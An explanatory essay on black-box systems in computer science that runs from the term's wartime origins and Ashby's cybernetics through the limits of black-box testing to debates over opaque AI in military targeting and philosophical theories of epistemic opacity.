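# The black box in computer science: accurate systems whose workings are unknown

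## What a black box is, and what can be learned from inputs and outputs alone

In computer science and engineering, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see without knowing how the system turns one into the other. A sealed amplifier, a program supplied without its source code and a rat in a laboratory maze can all be black boxes. People now use the term most often for artificial intelligence, particularly models that learn from data and whose workings their own builders cannot fully explain. In policy discussions, the term often refers only to systems that are also highly accurate, a definition the researcher Arthur Holland Michel set out in 2020. The wider concept is older, and there is a body of theory about what an observer can and cannot learn about such a system from the outside.

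### Where the term comes from

The term "black box" goes back to radar research in the Second World War. Engineers used it for a circuit that performed in a certain way and whose layout the user didn't need to know, as the historian of science Peter Galison explains in an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003).

The idea behind the word was already common among radio engineers. *Pragmatism at War* (Galison, 2001) describes how physicists picked it up. Short-wave radar needed hollow copper components, because the wires and capacitors of ordinary radio were about as long as the waves and acted as antennae. The physicists first tried to calculate the electric and magnetic fields inside each copper cavity, but the shapes were too complicated and the engineers kept changing them. Radio engineers had long avoided such calculations. For example, they replaced a loudspeaker,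 on paper, with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation between input and output, so they didn't have to calculate how its cardboard vibrates. American and Japanese physicists both learned to do the same.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same approach to a human being. An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim where the plane would be. Wiener built a device that followed a plane's movements for some tens of seconds, calculated their statistics and predicted the next ones. It treated pilot and aircraft as one unit, so if the plane rocked from side to side, it made no difference whether the cause was the pilot, the design of the plane or the wind. Najafi and Galison report that officials found the predictions uncanny, but that the predictions held for only a couple of seconds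 and that data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another.

Wiener developed cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, out of this work. According to *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020), its practitioners adopted the black box from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s and used it in many ways, including to model the human brain. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a full chapter in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), the field's founding book, Wiener defined a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, but about whose structure we need no information. Its opposite is a white box, which an engineer has built to a known plan to obtain a chosen relation between input and output. The physicist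 and philosopher Mario Bunge published a mathematical theory meant to cover physical, biological and social systems in *A General Black Box Theory* (Bunge, 1963). He called the theory "superficial" because it ignored what was in the box, and he wanted it to show the limits as well as the power of studying a system only from the outside.

An aircraft's flight recorder shares only its name with the black box of computer science. David Warren of the Aeronautical Research Laboratory in Australia invented the recorder in 1953, after a series of unexplained crashes of the Comet airliner, and had a demonstration model by 1957, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* traces the nickname to wartime slang for any secret equipment, while Aviation Week's *5 surprising facts about black boxes* calls its origin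 uncertain. Modern recorders are bright orange, and investigators recover them to read the data inside.

### Choosing not to look, and not knowing

The abstract of Barak's doctoral thesis in computer science, *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography* (2003), opens with a dictionary definition that describes the inner workings of a black box as "unknown or unspecified". The two adjectives fit different situations.

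Programmers often use code without considering how it works. Someone who calls a sorting routine passes in a list and gets it back in order, and doesn't need to read the source code even when it is available. Barak defines the term as computer scientists use it: using a program as a black box means running it on chosen inputs and using only the relation between input and output, without examining the code. In black-box testing, the tester likewise checks outputs against what the program should do and ignores how the program does it.

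In the other situation, the person dealing with the system really doesn't know how it works. Ashby's example is a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had become defective. Someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. A clinician is in a similar position when studying a patient with brain damage by asking questions and noting the answers.

Both kinds of observer work from inputs and outputs, but the programmer can also choose to read the code. How much that helps depends on the problem. For the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, there is a proof that having the code gives no advantage over running it. In cryptography, Barak found several cases where having the code does help. One concerns obfuscators, tools that would rewrite a program so that its code revealed nothing beyond what a user could learn by running it. Barak's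 thesis shows that even very weak forms of such a tool cannot exist. However, access to the code does not guarantee understanding, and a neural network can remain a black box to people who have all its parameters.

### Mapping and mechanism

An observer might want to know two things about a black box, its mapping and its mechanism. The mapping is which output goes with which input. The mechanism is the steps by which the system computes the output from the input. Two different mechanisms can have the same mapping.

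Suppose a box accepts whole numbers, and an observer finds that the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9. The box may multiply the input x by itself, as most people would guess. It could also add up the first x odd numbers, since 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Or it could look up the answer in a table with four rows. All three mechanisms produce the same outputs for the four inputs tried.

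For x = 4, multiplication and the sum of odd numbers both give 16, while the table has no row for it. But the record also fits a box that computes

x² + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3).

For x = 0, 1, 2 or 3, one of the factors in the long product is zero, so only x² is left. For x = 4, the product is 4·3·2·1 = 24, and the output is 40. With a constant k in front of the product, the output is 16 + 24k, which can be any number, depending on k. The observer can try x = 4, and an answer of 16 would rule out 40, but a longer product with the extra factor (x−4) would fit the longer record just as well.

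So the observer can't tell from the record how the box works or what it would output for untested inputs. The guess that the box squares its input may be excellent, but it depends on the observer's preference for simple rules or experience with other boxes.

An observer could also time the box, because adding up x odd numbers takes longer as x grows. Running time then counts as another output, and recording it rules out more mechanisms. It does not rule out a box that multiplies and then waits for as long as the addition would have taken.

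### What a record can yield

Ashby worked out in general terms what can be got from such a record, which the book calls a protocol: a list, in order of time, of the states of the input and the output. One example is a box with two input settings, α and β, and four possible output states, f, g, h and j. The experimenter watches it for 17 steps and then sorts the 16 transitions by what came before them. Whenever the output was f and the input α, the next output was again f; whenever it was f and the input β, the next was h. The whole record shrinks to a small table of next outputs:

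| Input setting | Output now f | Output now g | Output now h | Output now j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

With this table the experimenter can predict what the box will do, at least as long as it keeps behaving as before. All the information in the table was already in the record. Ashby concludes that everything one can know about a black box with given inputs and outputs comes from "re-coding the protocol; all that, and nothing more".

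The empty cell is there because the box was in state g only at the very start. No entry in the table leads back to g, so no input setting seen so far will let the experimenter fill the gap. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. A dramatic example is the initial state of an enemy mine that explodes under investigation.

The choice of what to observe also affects the result. A box may follow strict rules and still look erratic to an observer who cannot tell some of its states apart. Ashby describes a machine with five states, a to e, in which a leads to e, b stays at b, and c leads to a. An observer who sees a, b and c as one state will see it sometimes change and sometimes not. The remedy is to look for a finer distinction or an extra variable. A chemist, for example, may find that traces of chloride explain an inconsistent reaction. If that fails, the experimenter can settle for regularities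 in the averages.

Even a complete table of inputs and outputs would not determine the mechanism. Ashby cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who showed that an indefinitely large number of different networks of relays (switches worked by an electric current) can produce any given behaviour. For example, suppose a circuit should conduct only when relays X and Y are both energised. Two contacts in series, one for each relay, will do this. Adding a second X contact in series leaves the behaviour unchanged, and one can keep adding redundant parts indefinitely.

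The machines need not even be of the same kind. Ashby compares a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and slowed by a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit that has an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. Both obey an equation of the form

a·d²z/dt² + b·dz/dt + c·z = w,

where w is the input and z the output. If an engineer matches the electrical values to the stiffness, inertia and friction of the mechanical device, then any sequence of inputs, however long, produces the same outputs from both. With the middle of each machine covered up, no number of tests would tell them apart.

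Engineers can use this to copy a box without understanding it. In a method Wiener described, the experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of white boxes, whose outputs φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the terms of a known series. The product of two different terms averages zero, and the square of each term averages one. If the output of the black box is y = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, then the average of y·φ₁ is c₁, and the other coefficients follow in the same way. With suitable feedback, the white boxes adjust themselves until together they do what the black box does, though their internal structure, Wiener noted, "may be vastly different". Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Black Box Method* makes the same reservation but adds that the organisation of a successful model often suggests good hypotheses about the structure of the original. Confirming those hypotheses requires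 opening the box.

### What tests can refute

Testers usually want to know whether a system meets a given requirement, which is a narrower question than the one Ashby's experimenter asks. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) asked which requirements such tests can decide at all.

One simple model of a system is a set of input-output pairs. The same input may appear with several outputs, because a system may behave differently from one run to the next. Requirements on such a system can be of two types. An obligation is a requirement that the system show certain behaviours, such as a database letting users commit transactions. Adding behaviours to the system can never break an obligation. A prohibition is a requirement that certain behaviours never occur, such as committing malformed transactions, so removing behaviours can never break it.

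A test shows some of what a system does, but it cannot show that the system does nothing else. Torabi Dashti and Basin use this to prove that tests can refute a nontrivial requirement only if it is a prohibition, and can verify one only if it is an obligation. (A trivial requirement is one that every system meets or none does.) The requirement that a program output only lists in ascending order is a prohibition, so a single list out of order refutes it, but no number of correct lists can verify it. The requirement that a toy be able to answer "ask again later" is an obligation, so seeing that answer once verifies it, but failing to see it, however long the tester waits, does not refute it.

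One of their examples is similar to the record of squares. A tester sees a system return 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. The tester cannot conclude from this that the system returns every input unchanged, or that it is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A system capable of any behaviour could have produced the same two observations.

Many practical requirements combine both types. "Every input gets exactly one output" requires the system to answer and prohibits it from giving two different outputs for the same input. Tests can expose a system that gives two different outputs, but not one that fails to answer. For some requirements, no test can expose any violation. Suppose a simple privacy rule requires every output to be possible for at least two different inputs, so that nobody can infer the input from the output. A system that returns 0 for the input 0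 and never responds to any other input breaks this rule, but a tester can never rule out that some other input would also return 0.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin's result is stronger because it holds even for infinitely many tests. It also corrects the common belief that tests can never establish anything.

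How much a tester can learn from inputs and outputs depends on what the tester can already assume about the system. If the system is known to be deterministic, seeing the input 1 produce the output 1 once is enough to refute the claim that 1 can produce 0. If there are also only finitely many inputs, and earlier inputs don't affect later outputs, trying every input once reveals the entire mapping. Much everyday testing relies on assumptions like these. They have to come from the design or from reading the source code, which can show that a program will never do a certain thing.

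### How a machine-learning model is trained and scored

The black boxes in current debates are mostly machine-learning models, in which nobody writes down the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For example, a model might estimate whether a borrower will fail to repay a loan. Its inputs, called features, are measured properties of each case, such as income, existing debts and years in the same job. The model contains a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, ranging from a handful in a small model to billions in a large neural network. The developers start with training data, here a set of past loans whose outcomes they know. A training program runs the model on these loans, compares its outputs with the actual outcomes and changes the parameters to reduce the error, usually many times over. Wiener's self-adjusting white boxes worked on a similar principle.

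A good result on the training data means little, because a lookup table that stored every past loan would be right about all of them but useless for the next applicant. Developers therefore score the model on test data, which are cases held back from training. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the output is correct, and it can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If one borrower in a hundred defaults, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 99 per cent accurate but identifies none of the defaulters. Many studies therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a borrower who defaulted) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a model that gives every borrower the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

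Accuracy and AUC can differ for the same set of scores. Suppose three borrowers who defaulted have risk scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two who repaid have 0.6 and 0.2. If the lender predicts default for every score above 0.5, three of the five predictions are correct, an accuracy of 60 per cent. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer, and in five of them the defaulter has the higher score, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

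The test data and the model's answers are a record of inputs and outputs, and both scores summarize that record. The scores leave out much of even the mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, two models can each be right on 90 of the same 100 test cases and still disagree on 20 of them, if they have no mistakes in common.

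## Holland Michel's account: accurate systems that are not understood

In September 2020, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable. It came out on the second day of a Geneva meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats and experts met there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

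Many people already regarded predictability and understandability as vital. But as UNIDIR explained in its press release *Mystery Machines* (2020), it was still unclear what the two words meant for an intelligent system, how much of each international law required, and how anyone could measure or enforce the right amount. UNIDIR called the wider problem the "black box dilemma", a name already in use. Holland Michel examined both qualities at every stage of a military system's life and proposed steps for governments, armed forces and engineers.

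### Whether a black box has to be accurate

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood quotes the study's definition of a black box as a system "for which we know the inputs and outputs" but "can't see the process ...". This is close to the older engineering concept, but it applies only when observers can't look inside.

The quoted definition does not require the system to be accurate. The narrower sense of the term, which covers only highly accurate systems, comes from the discussion around the definition. People argue about opaque systems largely because some of them perform well. For example, in *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal analysis of such systems in weapons, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) write that opaque models "sacrifice transparency for performance". This association makes it easy to treat good performance as part of the term's meaning.

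Two simple cases show why that step is a mistake. Suppose an army buys a neural network to tell tanks from other vehicles in aerial photographs. The network is right about only 55 vehicles in 100, and nobody can tell how it reaches its answers. It fits the quoted definition, and it would be odd to deny that it is a black box because it is inaccurate. A program that multiplies two numbers by the method taught at school is always right, but its programmer can follow every step, so it isn't a black box to them.

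Now suppose the developers improve the network until it identifies 98 vehicles in 100 correctly in trials. The army then sends it to a snowy region, where it identifies only 60 in 100 correctly. If accuracy were part of the definition, the network would have been a black box in the trials and stopped being one in the snow, even though its parameters are the same and nobody has learned anything about how they work. Unlike people's knowledge of the mechanism, accuracy depends on the cases used to measure it.

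A second UNIDIR report, *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), deals with this kind of failure. An autonomous system needs data from its surroundings that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data for which its developers built and tested it. The report argues that such data are hard to get in war because conditions are harsh and change quickly, and an enemy may interfere on purpose. Users therefore cannot always expect a system to perform as it did in testing. Some failures are certain to result, but nobody can foresee which. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report (2021), Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous ones are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

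Accuracy matters more to the dilemma of whether to use a black box than to the definition of one. An army can easily reject a network that is wrong about 45 vehicles in 100. If the network is wrong about only two in 100, the army has a strong reason to use it, but also a reason to hesitate, because it doesn't know how the network works.

Even here, high accuracy isn't necessary. The army might want the network that is right about 55 of the 100 vehicles if human analysts were right about only 40, or if they took an hour over a photograph that the network handled in a second. Kwik and Van Engers list accuracy as only one of several reasons why armed forces automate. Humans can't react fast enough to stop some incoming missiles, and an autonomous system can keep working underwater, underground or under jamming, where a remote operator would lose contact. A black box therefore poses a dilemma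 when it seems to offer some advantage over the alternatives, even if that advantage is an illusion. The army with the 98 per cent network faced a real dilemma before it knew how badly the network would do in snow.

### Predictable, understandable, both or neither

In the summary of the 2020 study, Holland Michel writes that AI should do what we expect, and for intelligible reasons. The first requirement is predictability, or how well people can foresee what a system will do. The second is understandability, or how well they can grasp why it does it. A system can have either quality without the other.

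| | People can grasp why it acts as it does | People cannot grasp why it acts as it does |
|---|---|---|
| **People can foresee what it will do** | A missile that homes in on radar signals | A neural network that reads clearly written postcodes |
| **People cannot foresee what it will do** | A patrol robot that picks its route at random | An opaque threat detector that flags an unarmed person |

One of Wood's examples is the anti-radiation missile, which has been in service for decades. It finds and attacks objects that emit the kind of radio signal a radar station or jammer produces. A soldier who knows this can say what the missile will attack and why.

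Anyone who can read a postcode can predict the postcode network's output without knowing anything about its parameters, because the output is nearly always the postcode that the person reads.

The program that randomizes the patrol robot's route may be only a few lines long, and its purpose is obvious, since a guard with a fixed route is easy to avoid. Kwik and Van Engers note that developers may deliberately build randomness into a weapon so that enemies can't learn to manipulate it. Even someone who fully understands the program then can't predict what the weapon will do next.

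The threat detector example comes from *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026). Security staff use an opaque system to identify objects, and it marks an unarmed person as a threat for reasons they could not have anticipated. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the detector were part of a weapon that fires without human approval, the mistake could kill someone before anybody checked the video.

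Accuracy is different from both of these qualities. A network that labels every vehicle a tank is perfectly predictable, but if 20 vehicles in 100 are tanks, its accuracy is 20 per cent. High accuracy makes a system predictable only to people who already know the right answers. Someone who has inspected all 100 vehicles can foresee nearly every output of the 98 per cent network. But the army wants the network for vehicles that nobody has inspected. For those vehicles, its operators can expect the output to be right without knowing what it will be.

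Later writers on military AI distinguish unpredictability from lack of explainability but differ on which of them the term "black box" describes. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term when discussing lack of explainability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses it under unpredictability, for models whose behaviour is hard to foresee in all scenarios. The postcode network is a black box in the first paper's sense but hardly in the second's, because its behaviour is largely predictable.

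Holland Michel's first proposal, meant to prevent this sort of confusion, was to establish common terms and a common way of framing predictability and understandability. The second was to look at what people outside the military were doing about both. The third was to study what determines the appropriate level of each, and the fourth was to develop standard metrics for grading them. The last was to find out whether training and testing could give people a robust understanding of an AI system and prepare them for its unpredictability.

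### The drone in the tunnels

Wood accepts Holland Michel's definition but disputes part of the account of predictability. The disagreement concerns a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. Holland Michel supposes that the drone is exceptionally reliable and has a high degree of "technical predictability", but its operators don't know what it will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and holds that all autonomous systems have some of it, because people build them for situations that operators can't anticipate.

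A very simple drone would have the same problem. Suppose its only rule is to take the left branch at every fork unless something blocks it. Its programmers know exactly what it will do at any fork. But if it passes ten forks, and the left branch may be open or blocked at each, nobody outside the tunnels can say which of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of turns it will make.

Wood agrees that nobody can know this in advance but doesn't find it troubling, because soldiers on the same mission would be unpredictable in the same way, and so would any computer that always gives the same output for the same input. Wood thinks the right question is whether people can predict what the system will do in a given situation. To do that, they need to know which output the system gives for each input, but they can't be expected to know which input will come next.

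The left-turning drone passes Wood's test, because anyone can work out the mapping from the rule. With an opaque drone, people know only how it responded in the situations where they tried it. As with the record of squares, those responses don't settle how it will respond in new situations. To predict what the drone will do in a new tunnel, its operators need some reason to think the tunnel resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Wood concedes that no training can cover every scenario from every angle and in every kind of weather, and that an AI system may therefore act in novel ways. So the operators of an opaque drone may know neither what it will meet nor how it would respond to some of the things it might meet.

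Holland Michel's point also partly applies to systems that pass Wood's test. A commander who has to judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians needs to know what will probably happen. Knowing that the weapon will strike any vehicle of a certain type isn't enough if the commander has no idea how many such vehicles are parked beside houses. For that, the commander needs better information about the place, and an explanation of the weapon's workings wouldn't help.

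### Opaque weapons and the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits how armed forces may fight, mainly to protect people who take no part in the fighting. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. All these rules require somebody to foresee what a weapon will do.

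According to Kwik and Van Engers, military competition pushes armed forces towards weapons that make such foresight harder. If one side automates to act faster, the other has to automate too or fall behind. Most military automation used to involve simple movements or clear rules, but armed forces now want systems that can classify targets and decide which to engage first. It is also hard to write rules for a battlefield. A weapon's sensors show only part of the scene, the same action can have different results, other people and machines react to it, and the situation may change while the system is computing. Models that learn from data can handle such conditions more flexibly, but they are usually more opaque.

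No rule of the law of war mentions opaque AI, but Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a fully opaque weapon, one with no interpretability at all, would be inconsistent with states' obligations. It would frustrate legal requirements during development, during use and in later investigations. Their conclusion still allows for many partly opaque systems, for which they recommend that states balance transparency and performance, getting as much performance as they can within the limits of the law. This advice assumes that transparency reduces performance, which some computer scientists dispute.

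Wood sees much less need for explanations. If soldiers can reliably predict when a weapon will work and when it won't, that may be enough to use it lawfully, even if they couldn't repair or design it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and Wood argues that where there is opaque AI, the opacity may be harmless. For example, software outperformed human pilots in several respects in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat competition connected with a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The software is almost certainly opaque, but Wood thinks there is little chance of hitting the wrong target in a fight between jet fighters.

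That argument works only if the opaque part of a system is confined to harmless decisions. Kwik and Van Engers warn that the same perception software may control both navigation and target recognition. They therefore want lawyers to examine a weapon's functions together, including those that seem unrelated to the use of force.

Wood also doubts that explanations would be much use to soldiers in combat. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation given before the mission would have to cover so many situations that it would be either too long to use or incomplete. A person supervising the weapon may have only seconds to read an explanation, and a short one would leave out subtle factors, while a long one may require an engineer's training to understand. Explanations might even do harm if they led commanders to believe that any trained operator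 could handle any system. These predictions are plausible, and trials with operators could test them.

Wood does think that explanations help engineers design a system and find out why it went wrong. So the dispute with Kwik and Van Engers is mostly about the period in between, when the weapon is in use. Wood holds that a commander who can predict a weapon's behaviour doesn't also need to understand it. For an opaque weapon, that prediction has to come from tests and experience.

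### Whether good test results are enough

Other writers on military AI put more weight on explanations. *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues for making explainability a priority again in target selection. It opens with Habsora, an AI system that Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza. The title of Lindelauf and Meerveld's 2025 paper, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, states their position.

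Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes the opposite view. Wood imagines an opaque military system that works as intended under a great many test conditions, and argues that people could reasonably trust it to be capable and reliable. We trust other people without seeing into their minds, and soldiers have long trusted dogs. Wood wants the people in charge of an opaque system to think of themselves as its handlers, who train with it and get a feel for when it is likely to misbehave.

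The comparison with dogs also shows a weakness in this view. Wood says that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. But Wood adds in a footnote that owners are not always as successful at predicting what their pets will do, and that prediction takes at least some technical knowledge. Familiarity can thus increase trust more than it improves prediction, which would be dangerous with a weapon.

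In their joint article, Wood and Rebera are more cautious. They think that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. They describe a commander who is coping with an enemy build-up but would be overwhelmed if a second front opened. If simpler systems and other officers couldn't take over enough of the work, she might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles to free her attention for harder decisions. Although Wood and Rebera defend opaque systems, they say she should not use this one unless she knows roughly how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be.

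William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks whether test results can make up for not knowing how a system works. In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, he worries that a system might reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons. The same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer. In the tank example, the network might have learned to recognise the muddy tracks tanks leave. It would do well in trials on wet ground, and its score alone would not reveal the problem.

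Boothby accepts that any fair assessment has to compare AI with human decision-makers, who also make mistakes. But in Boothby's view, people can identify and understand a human error and learn from it, while with an AI system they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. Even if two decision-makers were each wrong once in a hundred cases, it would be better to have the one whose errors people can find and correct.

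Boothby doesn't conclude that the law should ban every system that people can't explain. Some weapons already search for and identify targets autonomously, and a state fighting for its survival is unlikely to give up a significant advantage. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds that vary by use. On a scale from zero to ten, a system that decided whether to use nuclear weapons might need a ten. Testers would have to measure how opaque a system is and try it on the kinds of data and tasks it would face in use. Holland Michel set out much the same tasks in 2020, calling for research on appropriate levels and for standard metrics.

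Even with a good scale, a state could announce that its weapon had passed every test, and other countries would be unable to check. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects armed forces to be more willing to make sure that their own operators understand a system than to let outsiders evaluate it, since details of how it works could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with its operation.

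## What exactly is unknown, and to whom

An army that hides a weapon's design from foreign inspectors knows more about the weapon than they do. But the army's own engineers may be unable to say how the weapon's software recognises a tank. They can read every parameter and repeat every calculation, so in one sense they know everything about how the software turns inputs into outputs. The gap in their knowledge is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

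### Arithmetic without a description

The network has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. It computes two intermediate values, or hidden units, and then combines them:

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The function max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Many large networks use the same function. There are only four possible inputs:

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output |
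|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A clerk could use the formulas to compute every output correctly without noticing this. Suppose the inputs, a and b, record whether two managers have approved a payment, and an output of 1 releases the money. Anyone given the one-sentence description above can see at once that the network blocks every payment both managers approved. Someone with only the formulas would have to work through them to find this fault.

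"Exactly one of the two" describes only the mapping. To describe the mechanism, one can say that h1 counts the inputs that are 1, and that h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, in which case the network subtracts 2 from the count. As with the record of squares, other mechanisms would give the same four outputs.

Size makes the task harder. Thirty yes-or-no inputs already give more than a billion combinations to tabulate. A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 317 years to work out a single token from a ten-billion-parameter model, and would end up with a very long list of numbers. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. Someone who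 used a computer to follow every molecule in a glass of water would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it.

The hidden units of a large network are also harder to label than h1 and h2. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated concepts. One proposed reason, called superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore have to identify meaningful parts of the network before they can describe what those parts do.

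### Secrecy, skill and scale

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a neural network that has millions of parameters. Its inputs include income, date of birth and home address. One applicant gets a high risk score, 0.794, and the bank refuses the loan.

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity, all of which could affect this applicant. The bank may keep the model secret to stop competitors from copying it or applicants from gaming it. If a court ordered the bank to hand over the code and parameters, the applicant might lack the technical skill to read them. An engineer hired to help would then face the opacity caused by the scale of machine learning and the way it works. Burrell traced this opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

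Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy but doesn't teach anyone to read code, and neither disclosure nor training would let the engineer take in millions of parameters. The term "black box" can obscure which of these problems is present. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debts is easy to understand, but it is a black box to applicants if the bank won't show it to them. The bank could end that opacity at any time by disclosing the scorecard.

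Philosophers have mostly focused on the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) explicitly sets the other two kinds aside.

### Opaque to someone, at some time

Humphreys gave the most widely used definition while writing about computer simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)

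By this definition, the loan model's opacity is always relative to a particular person and time. The model may be opaque to the applicant and less so to the engineer, who may know more on Friday than on Monday. The word "all" makes the definition strict, because lacking knowledge of just one element is enough to make the model opaque to someone. Humphreys remarks that readers could define partial opacity themselves.

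Humphreys says that which elements count as relevant depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik proposes that an element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain the output or some other part of the process. For many people, parameters aren't elements of this kind. The applicant, for example, couldn't explain the output by citing the fact that parameter 48,211 equals −0.37.

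Zednik also reads "impossible" in a practical sense, as depending on a person's time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make a once essentially opaque process knowable. On this reading, the claim that people can never understand large networks is partly a prediction about what future tools will be able to do.

Creel disagrees with Humphreys mainly about what a person would gain by following every step of a computation. In a 2004 book, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that speed isn't the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. More importantly, a person could check every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result, like the clerk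 with the three formulas. Weinberg's remark about the computer tape supports Creel here, and Humphreys quotes it with approval, so Creel and Humphreys are closer than their dispute suggests.

### The rule, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about a computation. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others.

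For the loan model, functional transparency would mean knowing the rule the network has learned, perhaps that large debts matter little for applicants whose income is rising. The engineer doesn't know this rule. The code is probably short and clear, since most of it multiplies and adds, and the engineer can trace a given applicant's data through it. The engineer also understands the learning algorithm that set the parameters, but this is different from the algorithm the network learned.

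The score of 0.794 could also have a cause that appears in neither the rule nor the code. If a teller typed the day of birth where the system expected the year, only a record of that run would show it. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and make a correct program give a wrong result.

Failures of structural transparency are common in ordinary scientific software. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors unknown to their field, although everyone involved knew what the programs were meant to calculate. A system can also lose functional transparency without any machine learning. Programmers of climate models add local fixes that make a model work but have no basis in theory, and with enough of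 these fixes nobody can be sure which algorithm the whole program carries out.

### Opacity of use and opacity of training

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Anders Søgaard (2023) distinguishes opacity in how a network is used from opacity in how it is trained. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Likewise, the loan applicant might ask which details raised the score, or which past borrowers' records caused the network to raise it for those details.

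Søgaard then asks which properties of neural networks cause each kind of opacity. Networks are large and usually nonlinear, they work with continuous values, and their parameters have no assigned meaning. Developers also train them incrementally, on small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

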